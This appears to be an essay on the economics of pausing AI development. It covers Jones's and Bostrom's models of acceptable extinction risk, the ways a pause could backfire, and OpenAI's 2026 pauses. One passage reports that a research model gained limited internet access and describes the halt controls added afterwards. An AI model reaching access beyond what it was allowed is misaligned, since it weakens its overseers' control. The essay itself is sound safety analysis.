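Bostrom's results depend mostly on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. In his basic model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses when to stop using it.

Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI makes people richer by a proportion g, but they lose everything with probability δ. It is worth continuing until

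v = g/δ.

Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1%, and v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is now 6. People should then stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
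| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are, so people continue to gain from growth and are willing to take a large risk for it. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. In this example, a year of life now gives 6 units of wellbeing and unlimited wealth could raise that to only 7, so people would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for instant, unlimited wealth.

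Longer life changes this result because extra years do not lose value the way extra possessions do. If AI also doubled lifespans, the best possible outcome would be worth 14 units for every 6 today, and a risk of up to 57% would be acceptable. Both Jones and Bostrom therefore accept much higher risks when AI brings large medical gains than when it brings only wealth.

People may also value each extra century of life less than the one before. Bostrom allows for this with a mild curvature of 0.26, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93% in his simplest choice, between launching now and never launching. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to roughly 30%. Someone who would refuse a coin toss between death and a doubled lifespan has some reason to prefer the more cautious figures.

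On the total view, the case for safety changes little if each person benefits less and less from extra wealth or years of life. Most of the value comes from the number of future people rather than how rich each one is, and extinction would prevent nearly all of those lives.

### What could go wrong with a pause

Even when the loss from delay is almost zero, a badly designed pause could raise the risk of catastrophe or make the future worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen, and four are especially important on the total view.

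A careful developer who waits could lose the lead to a careless one. Suppose the careful developer's system carries a 10% risk now and would carry 8% after a year's work, while the rival's would carry 20%. Waiting the full year lowers the total risk only if the rival has less than a one-in-six chance of launching first. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it can end when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, so such a pause would be short.

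An international agreement would allow a longer pause, but it might drive AI development into secret programmes or to countries that refuse to sign. An exemption for national security could move it into the military. These risks are good reasons to insist on inspections and include the main competitors, but weaker reasons to reject a pause altogether, because one that covered the leading American and Chinese projects could still help even if a distant third project continued.

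Hardware could also accumulate during a pause. If companies stopped training larger models but kept buying chips and improving algorithms, AI capabilities could leap suddenly when the pause ended, and society would have had less experience with intermediate systems. If a year of safety research removed one percentage point of risk and the leap added two, the pause would have increased the overall risk. Limiting the growth of computing power or lifting the restrictions gradually would reduce this danger, though a limit on computing power would require much closer supervision of the industry.

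On the total view, the worst outcome would be a pause that never ended. If humanity needs advanced AI to settle space, a permanent ban would lose most of the future even if nobody died. If the chance of success is 80% and a pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. This is slightly more than it would need to if only people alive today counted.

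But the ban would have to last for almost all of the future to do that much damage. A ban that collapsed after a thousand years would put only about one part in 5 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach, not counting losses from any catastrophes during the wait. Governments would also have to maintain the ban without the advanced AI that might make a regime permanent. An endless pause therefore seems unlikely, though a tyranny created to enforce a shorter one could still cause terrible harm.

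These objections are reasons for a pause with a clear purpose, wide participation and conditions for ending it. They give little reason to hurry when careful developers have time to spare.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses OpenAI announced in 2026 lasted days or weeks. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

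About 1.9 million people died worldwide during the eleven days of the second pause. Under Andreessen's reasoning, some of those deaths might count against the pause, but all of them would count only if it delayed the end of disease and ageing by the full eleven days. A pause at one company might not delay the field at all.

Even on that extreme assumption, the pause would have been worthwhile for people alive today if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. On the total view, a reduction of about three in 100 billion would have been enough. Nobody has measured how much the new controls improved safety, but they addressed a specific failure that had just occurred.

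Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This delay is closer to the pause before release that Bostrom recommends, although his model usually favours waiting for months or years once AGI exists.
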